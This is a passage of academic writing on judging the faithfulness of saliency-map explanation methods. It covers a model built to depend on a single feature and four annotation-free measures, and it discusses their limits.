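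Researchers who build the model as well as the data don't need the assumption that Zhang and colleagues criticise. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite an experiment by Slack and colleagues that uses a model built to depend on only one feature. Any saliency map of this model that highlights another feature must be unfaithful. This is a good way to catch bad saliency methods, but it doesn't show which method is right for a model that combines many features.

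Zhang and colleagues propose judging maps without any annotations, using four measures:

- how close the highest and lowest scores are to Shapley values;
- how well the network's internal features survive when the lowest-scoring pixels are hidden;
- how little the map changes when part of the image is covered;
- how similar the map is to those of other methods.

The first measure uses Shapley values as the ground truth, although they are the same for "x₁ or x₂" as for "x₁ and x₂". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that explanations shared by several methods don't always reflect what the network does. The measures can help a developer reject a saliency method before using it in an explanation loss, but they can't supply the target for that loss.
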